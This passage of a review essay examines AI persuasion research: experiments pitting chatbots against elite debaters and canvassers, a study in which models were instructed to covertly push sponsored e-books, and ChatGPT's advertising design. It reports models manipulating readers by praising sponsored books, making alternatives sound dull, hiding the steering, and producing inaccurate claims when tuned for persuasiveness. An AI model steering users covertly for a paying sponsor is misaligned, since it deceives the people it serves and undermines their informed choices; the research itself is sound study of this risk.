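The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI figure is an average for the first two experiments. The average over all three was 12.9 points, which is 4.6 points above the debaters, 5.6 above the tournament winners and 5.9 above the canvassers. Talent, training and prize money together lifted the best uncoached humans 3.6 points above a random online worker, which is less than AI's lead over those humans. In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI, but AI stays ahead even under the assumptions about dropouts that are least favourable to it.

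To check whether the average hid a few exceptional persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. This method pulls individual results towards the group's average because each person held only a limited number of conversations. Without that adjustment, three persuaders were significantly ahead of the AI, fewer than the roughly sixteen expected by chance.

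AI also led on all ten policies. Its lead was 8.7 points among listeners who started out fairly hostile to the policy and 3.7 among those fairly favourable to it. This difference may partly reflect the scale, since someone who starts near the top has little room to move up. The lead was a little smaller among people who knew the subject well.

Chess and Go players have improved by studying the programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI, read its instructions and reviewed their own transcripts, which showed how far each conversation had shifted the listener's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in a transcript. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. But in a direct comparison with their earlier results,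 they were only 1.0 point more persuasive, a difference that could be chance, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

### Speed and volume

A debater's typical reply was 54 words long and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's advantage, the researchers slowed its replies and shortened them to roughly match the debaters'. The models followed word limits only loosely, so the team reset the target every day until the running average length matched the debaters'. At human speed and length, the AI's estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

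The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Listeners' scores for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their scores for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and the slowed AI seemed more human to them. Across all human and AI groups, average claim density predicted persuasive effect very closely. After adjusting for claim density, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasive effect between humans and the full-speed AI.

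Other work supports the idea that people respond to the content of the arguments. *Just the Facts* (2026) asked 584 people whom an AI had talked out of conspiracy beliefs what had persuaded them. Most named facts, evidence and logic that fitted their own case, and far fewer mentioned the AI's expertise or trustworthiness. People are not always good at explaining why they changed their minds, but these answers are consistent with the experiments.

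But claim density cannot be the whole explanation. Slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the number of claims. The coached debaters' results also fit this explanation poorly. The reported increase implies that they made only four or five claims per conversation after coaching, yet they matched a slowed AI that made about 12. Between the uncoached debaters and the full-speed AI, each doubling of claims goes with very roughly 1.5 extra points, so the slowed AI should have been about two points ahead. When the researchers included the slowed AI in their comparison, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at equal claim density, just short of statistical significance. The full-speed AI made many more claims than the debaters, who seem to have persuaded more with each one.

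Newer models may be widening this difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion instructions and 60 of the positions from the *Levers* study, and counted 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier study. The newer model is the most likely reason, although the study did not compare models under controlled conditions.

A long list of supporting facts should count for less when the persuader had many more to choose from, as with the pill seller's unreported trials. An AI can cite thirty facts for either side of a question, but the listeners in these experiments did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human, so they could not easily have discounted the facts they heard for this reason.

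### True and false claims

The listeners could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that both persuaded about equally. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

In the *Levers* study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate. Telling the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

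The falsehoods seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, less persuasive. A company that requires its agent to tell the truth may lose few sales, but a careless company will not lose many either, because its customers will not notice the errors. An agent that makes only true claims can still leave out facts that hurt its case, as the car agent did with the size of the boot.

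Whether AI persuasion leaves the public worse informed also depends on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much human political advocacy is selective or misleading. A chatbot that is right four times out of five might inform people better than a dishonest leaflet.

### Real money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people give up nothing by stating an opinion on a questionnaire. Listeners had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked for a median of ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK, or had a neutral chat. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

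According to the paper's first version, the AI raised donations by 17.2 percentage points of the bonus compared with the neutral chat, or about 17 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.4 points, or about 6 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain concretely what an individual donation achieves, because earlier work suggested that giving people a lot of general information is less effective at getting them to act. Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on six other techniques that nobody had told it to use, such as stirring emotion and helping people make a plan to give.

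This advantage is larger than the one AI had with opinions, and it comes from the setting closest to commercial work, but it still amounts to only pennies. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a review for the research organisation Forethought, objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations. Someone who has just received an unexpected pound may give it away readily, but a monthly direct debit is a different decision. The canvassers also worked without the voice and physical presence they would have on a doorstep.

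### What was left after several months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the listeners to answer the questions again. For most people, the policy conversations had taken place five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could no longer distinguish from zero. Listeners from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much of it they donated. This follow-up was not preregistered.

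About 15% of the AI's original effect on opinions therefore remained. The *Levers* study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two results are compatible with a gradual fade, like the one Kalla and Broockman found for early campaign contact in their field experiments.

How much this fading matters depends on how soon people decide after the conversation. An online shopper can buy within a minute, so fading doesn't protect them. A campaign would have to talk to voters shortly before the election, when they are hardest to persuade, or talk to them repeatedly. Nobody in these experiments had repeated conversations with the same persuader about one policy over several months, but a company whose assistant people consult every day could arrange them. Repetition might sustain or strengthen the effect, but it might also give people time to discover that the assistant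 is biased, as Claude's quiz partners apparently did.

### Whether this is superpersuasion

The AI beat elite debaters by about five points on a 100-point scale, which made it roughly one and a half times as effective but falls short of superpersuasion. Its lead disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did, so the experiments give no sign that it had discovered arguments or psychological tricks beyond human reach. Its nearly threefold advantage in donations comes closer to superpersuasion, but one experiment with a £1 bonus is too little to settle the question. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) limits even the weaker claim, that AI is more persuasive than human experts, to "short text conversations".

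The people in those conversations were volunteers paid to spend a quarter of an hour reading long messages. Outside the study, many of them would have left the chat. The persuaders were strangers to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that the AI might not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts. The chat software also handicapped the humans somewhat. It blocked everyone from pasting text, to prevent the use of AI-written replies, and it stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer. A canvasser who could paste in prepared paragraphs might have closed part of the gap.

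Linch goes further and places current AI between an ordinary person and an average professional. Linch defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, shaping the public mood and founding ideologies. Linch also gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion in everyday life than to the experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also stresses this scarcity. But the lack of visible effects may reflect limited reach more than limited skill. For one-to-one text conversations with a willing listener, the experiments are better evidence than a general impression of the world, and in them AI outperformed every human tested.

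These experiments do not show the AI's lead growing quickly. The AI's 13.9 points in 2026 are below the 15.9 that the *Levers* study estimated for the best combination of 2025 methods, although the two studies used different policies and control groups. Larger models alone would be a slow route to superpersuasion, because at 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computation, doubling the 10.6-point effect of a leading 2025 model would take several million times as much. Adding more facts is limited by how much people will read. A 294-word reply already takes most people more than a minute, and going from 37 claims to 74 would add perhaps a point and a half if people read them all. A much bigger advantage would probably have to come from better-chosen facts or from something these experiments left out, such as months of familiarity with an assistant that has usually been right.

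## A shopping assistant told to sell sponsored books

In the contests with human experts, each persuader argued for a single policy or charity. A shopping assistant instead describes several products to someone who already wants one of them, so a seller who pays for its help only needs it to change which one the shopper takes. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well current models do this. They invited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose a free one from a catalogue of 5,495 well-liked titles with an average price of $7.40. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books they saw as "sponsored", and most readers did not know this. If promotion had no effect, about 20% of readers would choose a sponsored book.

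The experiment had five versions of the shop. In the first, readers used an ordinary search page with ten results at a time and the two sponsored books at the top. In the other four, they talked to a chatbot that offered five books at a time, one of them sponsored. It ran on one of five leading models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B or Gemini 3 Pro. In the placement version, the chatbot put the sponsored book first but used the catalogue's descriptions. In the persuasion version, the chatbot had system prompt instructions to write the descriptions itself, push readers strongly towards sponsored books and never disclose that it was doing so. The labelled version kept the sales instructions but removed the ban on disclosure. A notice warned readers that the chatbot would promote some products, and each sponsored book carried a "Sponsored" label. In the concealed version,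 the chatbot had to persuade readers without raising suspicion and keep all its descriptions similar in length.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after learning of the steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement only | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
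| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

Readers who said they had noticed bias then picked out the books they thought the shop had favoured. Detection accuracy is the average share of these picks that were right, counting zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. Most readers had noticed nothing, so they scored zero. In the persuasion version, readers who noticed something were right about 80% of the time.

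Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, since the gap between the search page and the placement chatbot could be chance. The instruction to persuade added 34 points. It worked with all five models, with rates from 47.6% for GPT-5.2 to 67.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, though the differences between models could also be chance. Salvi and colleagues stress that persuasion nearly tripled the rate for search, but that comparison is a little generous because top placement on their search page had almost no effect. Placement presumably does more on real shopping sites, or companies would not pay for it.

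The assistant's task was also easy. All five books were the catalogue's closest matches to the reader's request, so a small advantage could decide the choice, and the researchers had asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere. Even so, 39% chose an unsponsored book, so the result falls well short of superpersuasion.

The experiment does show that a principal can direct a persuasive agent with a page of instructions. In the persuasion and concealed versions, the system prompt told the models that readers had consented to deception and would learn the truth afterwards. This was true, but a dishonest shop could write the same sentence. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have hidden their purpose without it. The labelled version had no such assurance, and the models promoted the sponsored books almost as hard.

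### How the models sold the books

The researchers identified eleven sales tactics and used three language models to find them in the chatbots' book descriptions, after checking the method against human judgement. In the persuasion version, superlatives and emotional language were 96 points more common in descriptions of sponsored than unsponsored books. Links to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common, and praise that nobody could verify from the catalogue was 43 points more common. Outright falsehoods were rare. The chatbots also made unsponsored books sound less appealing. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for these books, and flat descriptions that gave no reason to read the book were 42 points more common. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

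Making the alternatives look worse seems to have mattered more than praising the sponsored book. Other things being equal, readers were about 21 points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot gave caveats only about unsponsored books than when it treated all books alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for links to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their tactics during the conversation, and a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted some of them.

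A publisher advertising its own novel cannot rewrite the blurbs of the four novels next to it, but the assistant describes every option, and the other publishers have no chance to reply. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's courtroom example, the defence lawyer's ability to order another test protects the judge. The readers in the bookshop heard only one side, from an assistant that sounded impartial.

Persuasion raised sponsored choices 41 points above the 20% expected by chance, but only 21 points when the chatbots concealed it. When concealing, the chatbots wrote descriptions of similar length, so they could no longer dismiss the other books in a single line, and the gap in flat descriptions between sponsored and other books shrank from 42 points to 8. They also linked books to readers' tastes less often. Differences in tactics and wording statistically account for more than 90% of the lost effect.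 A more capable model might lose less. When the persuasion was concealed, readers chose sponsored books 50.6% of the time with Gemini 3 Pro and only 28.7% with DeepSeek v3.2, but with about 80 readers per model, this is weak evidence that the models really differ.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied other kinds of hidden steering in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a randomised trial with 233 people who were making decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Some talked to a neutral assistant, some to one with a hidden objective, and some to one that had both a hidden objective and established psychological tactics. The researchers concluded that people are susceptible to manipulation by the assistants with hidden objectives.

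An assistant can steer people by asking questions. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) simulates a shopping assistant that asks about the feature on which the sponsored product does best. Suppose a laptop maker pays for promotion and its machine has the longest battery life. The assistant asks the customer how much battery life matters and never mentions weight, which she cares about more. A second program, which knows nothing of the sponsorship, then recommends the laptop that best fits her answers. The simulation does not measure harm to real shoppers. But it points to a gap in a remedy that Salvi and colleagues suggest, among others, which is to separate recommendations from commercial aims. The questions would have to be separated from those aims too.

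### What the label changed

With the warning and label, the share of sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Labels may still reduce sponsored choices, since the margin of error runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of 4. The comparison is a little less secure because the two versions ran about two weeks apart with separately recruited readers. Even after a fall of 15 points, readers would have chosen sponsored books far more often than expected by chance.

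Only 39.9% of readers in the labelled version said they had noticed bias, although the shop had told them about the promotion. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since readers might not call openly labelled promotion "bias". Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers saw the label but did not apply it to the chatbot's arguments. That would have been hard to do, because the label disclosed that someone had paid to promote one book, but not that the other four sounded dull as a result. The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

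This is one experiment with one kind of label, and there is little else to compare it with. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test collection for advertising in chatbot answers, notes that researchers have done comparatively little systematic work on disclosure. It records which placements people prefer, with and without a "Sponsored" mark, but not what they would buy.

A shopper who suspects the assistant is steering them may have a simpler defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table probably helps because it gives every product the same headings, which leaves little room for faint praise. However, the study tested the models' answers, not what people bought, and shoppers who trust the assistant have no reason to ask for a table.

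Shoppers could also let an AI agent do the buying, but sellers can try to influence the agent too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) measures this in a mock shop, randomly varying the position, price and ratings of eight products and adding tags such as "Sponsored" or "Only 3 Remaining".

### Whether satisfied readers lost anything

After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 instead. Readers whom a chatbot had tried to persuade kept their book at least as often as the others. They were about as confident that the book suited them, and they rated the experience more highly than readers who had used the search page. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced readers.

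The test is too weak to support that conclusion. In every version, more than 60% of readers preferred $1 to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot nearly everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. People who care so little about having a book probably don't much mind which one they get.

The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let readers decide again. In the persuasion version, the share of readers keeping the book fell by about 5 points, but most readers had already given theirs up. Most of the roughly 152 who had kept their book kept it again, while 26, or about one in six, now took the dollar. On the search page, about one in thirteen of those who had kept their book switched.

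Whether those readers were harmed depends on what autonomy requires. On the simplest account, people choose well if they get what they want, and a seller harms them only by leaving them with something they like less than what they would otherwise have chosen. The experiment found no clear sign of such harm, though it could not show what each reader would have chosen without the chatbot. But persuasion changes what people want, so a superpersuasive agent could sell almost anybody almost anything and leave them content. The account would then imply that the most powerful persuader does the least harm, which is a serious weakness.

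The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014), avoids this by comparing what a consumer does under pressure with what she would have done in pursuit of her own interests. He builds on work by Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who in 1999 used "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit predictable errors of judgement, such as reading $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. Calo calls it "nudging for profit". He imagines a florist who charges a customer more after learning that she has just fought with her spouse. She may be delighted with the flowers but has still paid more than she needed to. Nobody in the book experiment paid for a book, so it could not measure this kind of loss.

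A second account is about whether the choice was informed. Readers in the persuasion and concealed versions did not know that their adviser had a stake in the outcome, so on this account their choices were defective even if they liked the book. The labelled version is harder to judge. Its readers may have known about the promotion and not minded it, but when the researchers explained the steering, they gave up their books at about the same rate as readers who had seen no label. Perhaps they learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the label, or perhaps people simply dislike hearing that they have been in a study of manipulation. In either case, the flat descriptions count against calling their choices informed, because a reader who gets one full description and four perfunctory ones knows too little about her options, even if the promotion is labelled.

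The third account, in *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), defines manipulation as influence that steers a person's decision without their awareness. Manipulation differs from open persuasion, which appeals to the person's judgement, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. It can still leave people better off. In the paper's example, you love martinis but know you should not drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of you are tempting you, not manipulating you, because you can see what they are doing. Other friends secretly arrange for you to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain, and you stay sober. They have manipulated you, even though you agree that it was the better decision.

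Susser and colleagues add that manipulation can wrong someone who would have made the same choice anyway, because people want their decisions to be their own. They borrow an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. On this view, neither the readers' satisfaction nor their later decision to keep the book excuses the secret steering. The readers had, however, agreed to take part in research that might deceive them, unlike a real shop's customers. In a survey of 48 people reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), 64.6% also called advertising in chatbot answers unacceptable, while 4.2% called it acceptable. The most common worry was about trust and objectivity. The sample is tiny, and people often put up with advertising that they say they dislike.

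It is less clear that the book assistant exploited anyone. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), a companion paper by the same three scholars, defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. Calo's example of a doughnut shop that texts a dieter when he is least able to resist clearly qualifies. The chatbots mostly used tastes that readers had volunteered, as a good bookseller would. The best argument that they exploited readers is that they took advantage of readers' trust in a seemingly neutral adviser, the sort of trust Maynard expects helpful AI to attract.

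Hidden influence also includes much ordinary shopkeeping, such as putting a slow-selling title at eye level. The informed-choice account seems the most useful of the three here. Under it, the shelf placement is acceptable because customers can still read the back of every book. It also explains what was wrong with the chatbot's descriptions, even when the sponsorship was public.

### The reply that all selling is influence

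Calo argues that digital selling does more than improve on the way shops have always steered customers, because it combines a salesperson's personal attention with the reach of mass advertising. He calls this the "systemization of the personal". A good salesperson adapts to each customer but can serve only a few people and has to guess a lot about them, while mass advertising reaches millions with much the same message. Calo accepts personalisation that helps the customer, such as a website that adjusts itself for a reader with poor eyesight. He would have regulators step in only where the interests of company and customer clearly diverge.

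He compares the assistant to estate agents who help people buy a house. In the American arrangement he describes, the buyer's agent gets part of the seller's commission and so earns more when the buyer pays more, and the agent also knows what the buyer can afford. Some jurisdictions therefore require these agents to deal fairly with buyers. A shopping assistant that takes money from sellers is in a similar position, and its users may not know that it earns a commission.

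The experiment supports this argument only in part. The placement chatbot had the same conversational format and did little to change choices, so the effect came from the sales instructions. But the experiment did not include a human bookseller on commission, and an enthusiastic one might also have sold the sponsored book to half the customers. The experiment does show that a shop can now have such a salesperson in every conversation at little cost. According to industry figures cited by Salvi and colleagues, 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

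The bookseller could also point out that e-books are cheap and that readers have weak preferences among five similar ones. This is a good reason not to apply the 61.2% figure to cars or mortgages. Susser and colleagues accept that people may tolerate more outside influence on what they buy than on how they vote. Salvi and colleagues list the single product, the low stakes and the single session as limitations, and note that repeated use could build either trust or suspicion. They add that a real advertiser would match products to customers instead of sponsoring books at random, which could make persuasion more effective.

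Readers with weak preferences lose less from persuasion than the publishers of the other books do. Without persuasion, each of the five books can expect about 20% of the choices. With it, the sponsored book takes 61% and each of the others just under 10%, so an unsponsored book loses about half its readers. Its publisher would then have to buy sponsorship to win them back. If all five publishers paid, each might return to its original share, but the assistant's owner would keep their money. Calo, following Hanson and Kysar, warns of a similar pressure on companies with scruples, which may lose customers to competitors without them. Over time, publishers would have to fund the promotion, for example by raising prices or spending less on the books themselves, so even readers who were happy with every purchase would bear part of the cost.

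Books are also a mild case because a reader can usually tell within a few chapters whether a recommendation was bad, and can trust the assistant less next time. If an assistant steers someone into a pension with high fees, that person may not realize for thirty years that it was a bad choice.

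## Advertising inside ChatGPT

ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026. OpenAI designed the system to keep sponsors out of the chatbot's answers, whereas in the bookshop experiment the assistant itself did the selling. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at 1.2 billion, about one in seven people worldwide. Advertisers have no trouble reaching these users, who start the conversations themselves, often about something they are thinking of buying.

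### How OpenAI came to sell advertising

In 2024, Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to *OpenAI's New Business Model* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Storyboard18 reported that advertising was to be a "last resort". In May 2025, OpenAI chose Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, to run its consumer applications. Digiday notes that she had earlier spent a decade at Meta, which depends on advertising for its revenue. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI discusses an ad-driven strategy centered on ChatGPT scale and media partnerships* described early internal talks about placing ads within answers as well as alongside them.

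*ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its first tests of ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, two days after Google insisted that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Altman cited the cost of running the systems and the number of people who would rather not pay. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points to leaked documents in which OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

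OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the tests were limited to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions had no ads. In March, OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In May, it opened a tool that let small businesses buy ad space themselves. By August, it had added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea to the pilots. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported ads in more than 40 countries on 31 August, and by late October OpenAI was reporting 89, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

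By the end of August, advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. This is fast growth for a business less than seven months old, but it comes to only about a dollar a year per weekly user. It was also far behind OpenAI's targets, which Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports as $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. If ads had earned money at the August rate since launch, OpenAI would still have needed almost $2 billion in the last four months of the year to meet the first target. The second would require about $80 a year from each of today's users. Meta took 17 years to pass $100 billion, according to AdExchanger.

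### From a conversation to an advertisement

OpenAI described the system on its *Engineering* page on 21 October 2026, and EconoTimes summarises the steps. Suppose a user who is expecting a baby asks how to fit a pram and two suitcases into a small hatchback. While ChatGPT writes its answer, the separate advertising system turns the context of the conversation into search queries, such as "family car with a large boot", and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so an advertisement for a "roomy estate" can match the question even though they share no words. Comparing the conversation with every advertisement would be slow, so the system uses an index that quickly finds close matches but may miss the closest.

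A language model trained for this job then interprets the chat and selects candidate advertisements. Osmundson (2026) notes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the model considers what the user wants across several turns. The question about suitcases might suggest a roof box, while an earlier remark about an unreliable engine might suggest a new car. Further checks assess whether each advertisement is eligible and relevant, and how likely people are to engage with it. Filters then apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, enforce OpenAI's policies and remove duplicates.

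An auction, rather than the language model, chooses which advertisement appears and sets the price. A typical pay-per-click auction multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance of a click, and the highest result wins. If a car maker bids $2 and has a 1% chance of a click, its advertisement is worth two cents each time it appears. A roof-box seller that bids $1 and has a 3% chance wins because its advertisement is worth three cents. Advertisers can therefore improve their chances by fitting the conversation better as well as by bidding more.

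Finally, the system drops any advertisement that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. It places the winning advertisement below ChatGPT's answer, and another model writes a neutral introduction. The visual format announced in October uses pictures to show products and how people might use them. OpenAI planned to test it first while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image, with the advertisement labelled and separate from that image.

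Advertisers can also tell OpenAI what people do after seeing an advertisement, either by adding a "pixel" (code that reports what visitors do) to their websites or by sending purchase records directly. OpenAI uses this data to show more relevant advertisements. Advertisers are therefore paying for the feedback on what persuades people, whereas Barnes expected the developer to pay for it.

### What the separation prevents

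The chatbot that led 61.2% of readers to a sponsored book did so partly by making the other books sound dull. Under OpenAI's design, ChatGPT can't do this for a sponsor, because the model that writes the answer runs separately from the one that nominates advertisements. If a user asks for five family cars, a sponsor can't influence which cars are listed or how they are described. The closest comparison is the experiment's placement-only chatbot. It had little effect, even though it included sponsored books among its recommendations, which OpenAI's rules forbid.

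The design also hides conversations from advertisers, who receive only totals such as the number of views and clicks. OpenAI's February rules barred advertisements on accounts it believed belonged to minors and in conversations about sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics, so a political party could not place its message below a question about an election.

The boundary of such a topic is less obvious. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT as Platform Reaches 1.2 Billion* (2026) lists WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose among the successful advertisers. The February rule restricts where an advertisement appears, so a diet company can presumably advertise below a recipe, even though the person asking for low-calorie dinners may be thinking about their health.

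The WeightWatchers campaign also gives some idea of how well the advertising works. A measurement company calculated that winning a customer through ChatGPT cost 15.3% less than through paid search, a useful saving but well within the range of ordinary marketing. The figure may overstate the benefit, because this kind of measurement counts purchases that might have happened without the advertisement. Someone asking a chatbot about diets may already have been about to join. OpenAI and several partners are exploring a better test, which compares sales between regions with and without the advertising. For Dose, another measurement company reported a statistically significant increase in sales.

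Other advertisers did less well. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) describes advertisements that drew a reasonable number of clicks but had problems after the click. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that OpenAI had turned to two outside companies for more advertisers while keeping control over what appears. None of this suggests that the advertising system is unusually persuasive.

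### What it leaves open

The system chooses advertisements using the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, past chats and stored memories. Users can switch this personalisation off. OpenAI says it will guard against very narrow targeting, but since February it has added targeting by place and "custom audiences", which usually let advertisers target particular lists of people, such as past customers. Even if the conversation is kept secret, advertisers can infer its probable topic from a click, for example when a couple click on an advertisement for a wedding venue.

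*First Look at OpenAI Ads* (Battelle, 2026) describes the arrangement as a promise not to sell users' data while leasing it "in aggregate" and targeting them personally. The same could fairly be said of most online advertising, but people reveal more to a chatbot. A search for "estate car" shows an interest in cars, while a long chat may also show what the user can afford, why they are hesitating and whose opinion they trust. The *Levers* study found that personal data made a chatbot's arguments only slightly more persuasive, but the data can also be used to choose whom to approach and when, which is how Kalla and Broockman's canvassers gained votes.

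Training is a harder problem, because keeping the two systems separate when ChatGPT answers doesn't change how OpenAI trained the answering model. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights objects that users cannot audit that training for commercial bias. Suppose someone asks whether to replace a slow laptop. "Clear some disk space" ends the conversation, while "yes, it may be time" leads to several more questions about laptops, each with room for an advertisement. If developers trained the model to increase engagement or advertising revenue, it could learn to give the second answer more often, even if it had no information about who the advertisers were.

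OpenAI denies that it does anything like this. Its stated policy is to optimise answers for what is most helpful to the user, and it told Axios that advertising does not influence the core model. There is no public evidence to the contrary. Outside researchers could look for evidence by putting a fixed set of such questions to versions of ChatGPT from before and after February 2026, and to chatbots without advertising, then counting how often each recommends a purchase. A difference would not prove a commercial motive, since models change for many reasons, but finding no difference would be reassuring.

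The policy may also change. OpenAI lists independent answers among the things that "will always remain true", but in its February announcement it also promised new formats, objectives and ways for businesses to interact with users. Battelle thinks this leaves almost everything open, and compares the modest first advertisements with the early ones on Google and Facebook. In the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, OpenAI's head of monetisation, Asad Awan, expected formats to become "more native", meaning they would fit more closely into how people use ChatGPT.

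If OpenAI or any other developer decided to let advertisers pay to influence its answers, the models would probably comply. *Just Ask for a Table* describes earlier work by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models. Most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when the operator nudged them towards it. Users' main protection is therefore the company's rule, backed by the design of its software, and the company can change both.

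### Advertisements that talk back

The clearest step towards a persuasive agent came on 16 September, when OpenAI announced tests of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an advertisement can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. The Korean news article *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that some American advertisers are taking part and that users can ask the agent about a product's specifications and uses. OpenAI labels the conversation as advertising and separates it from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier chat.

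The promise of independent answers doesn't cover what such an agent says, because its replies are the advertisement. The agent is much closer to the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Judging by the book experiment, the label may not help much. But a car maker's agent lacks one advantage that the book assistant had, because the user knows it speaks for a single company and can leave it to ask ChatGPT about the other cars.

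That protection depends on people telling the two speakers apart. In an April article about an outside company's plans for conversational advertising in ChatGPT, The Next Web (2026) noted that the format imitates the interface people came to use. A user who has trusted ChatGPT for a year may extend some of that trust to an advertiser's agent that appears in the same window and writes in much the same style.

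OpenAI also increasingly uses its AI to write ads and tailor them to each person, though the advertiser still sets the goal. Advertisers can enter a web address and have the AI propose text and pictures, and the system can adapt the wording to the conversation. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that an automated process can change headlines, resize images and translate text to make an ad more relevant, which may unnerve some advertisers.

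### Who sees the advertisements

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT shows ads only to adults who use the free plan or the low-cost Go plan. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day, while Go subscribers have to move to a more expensive plan. People with less money are therefore more likely to see ads below ChatGPT's advice.

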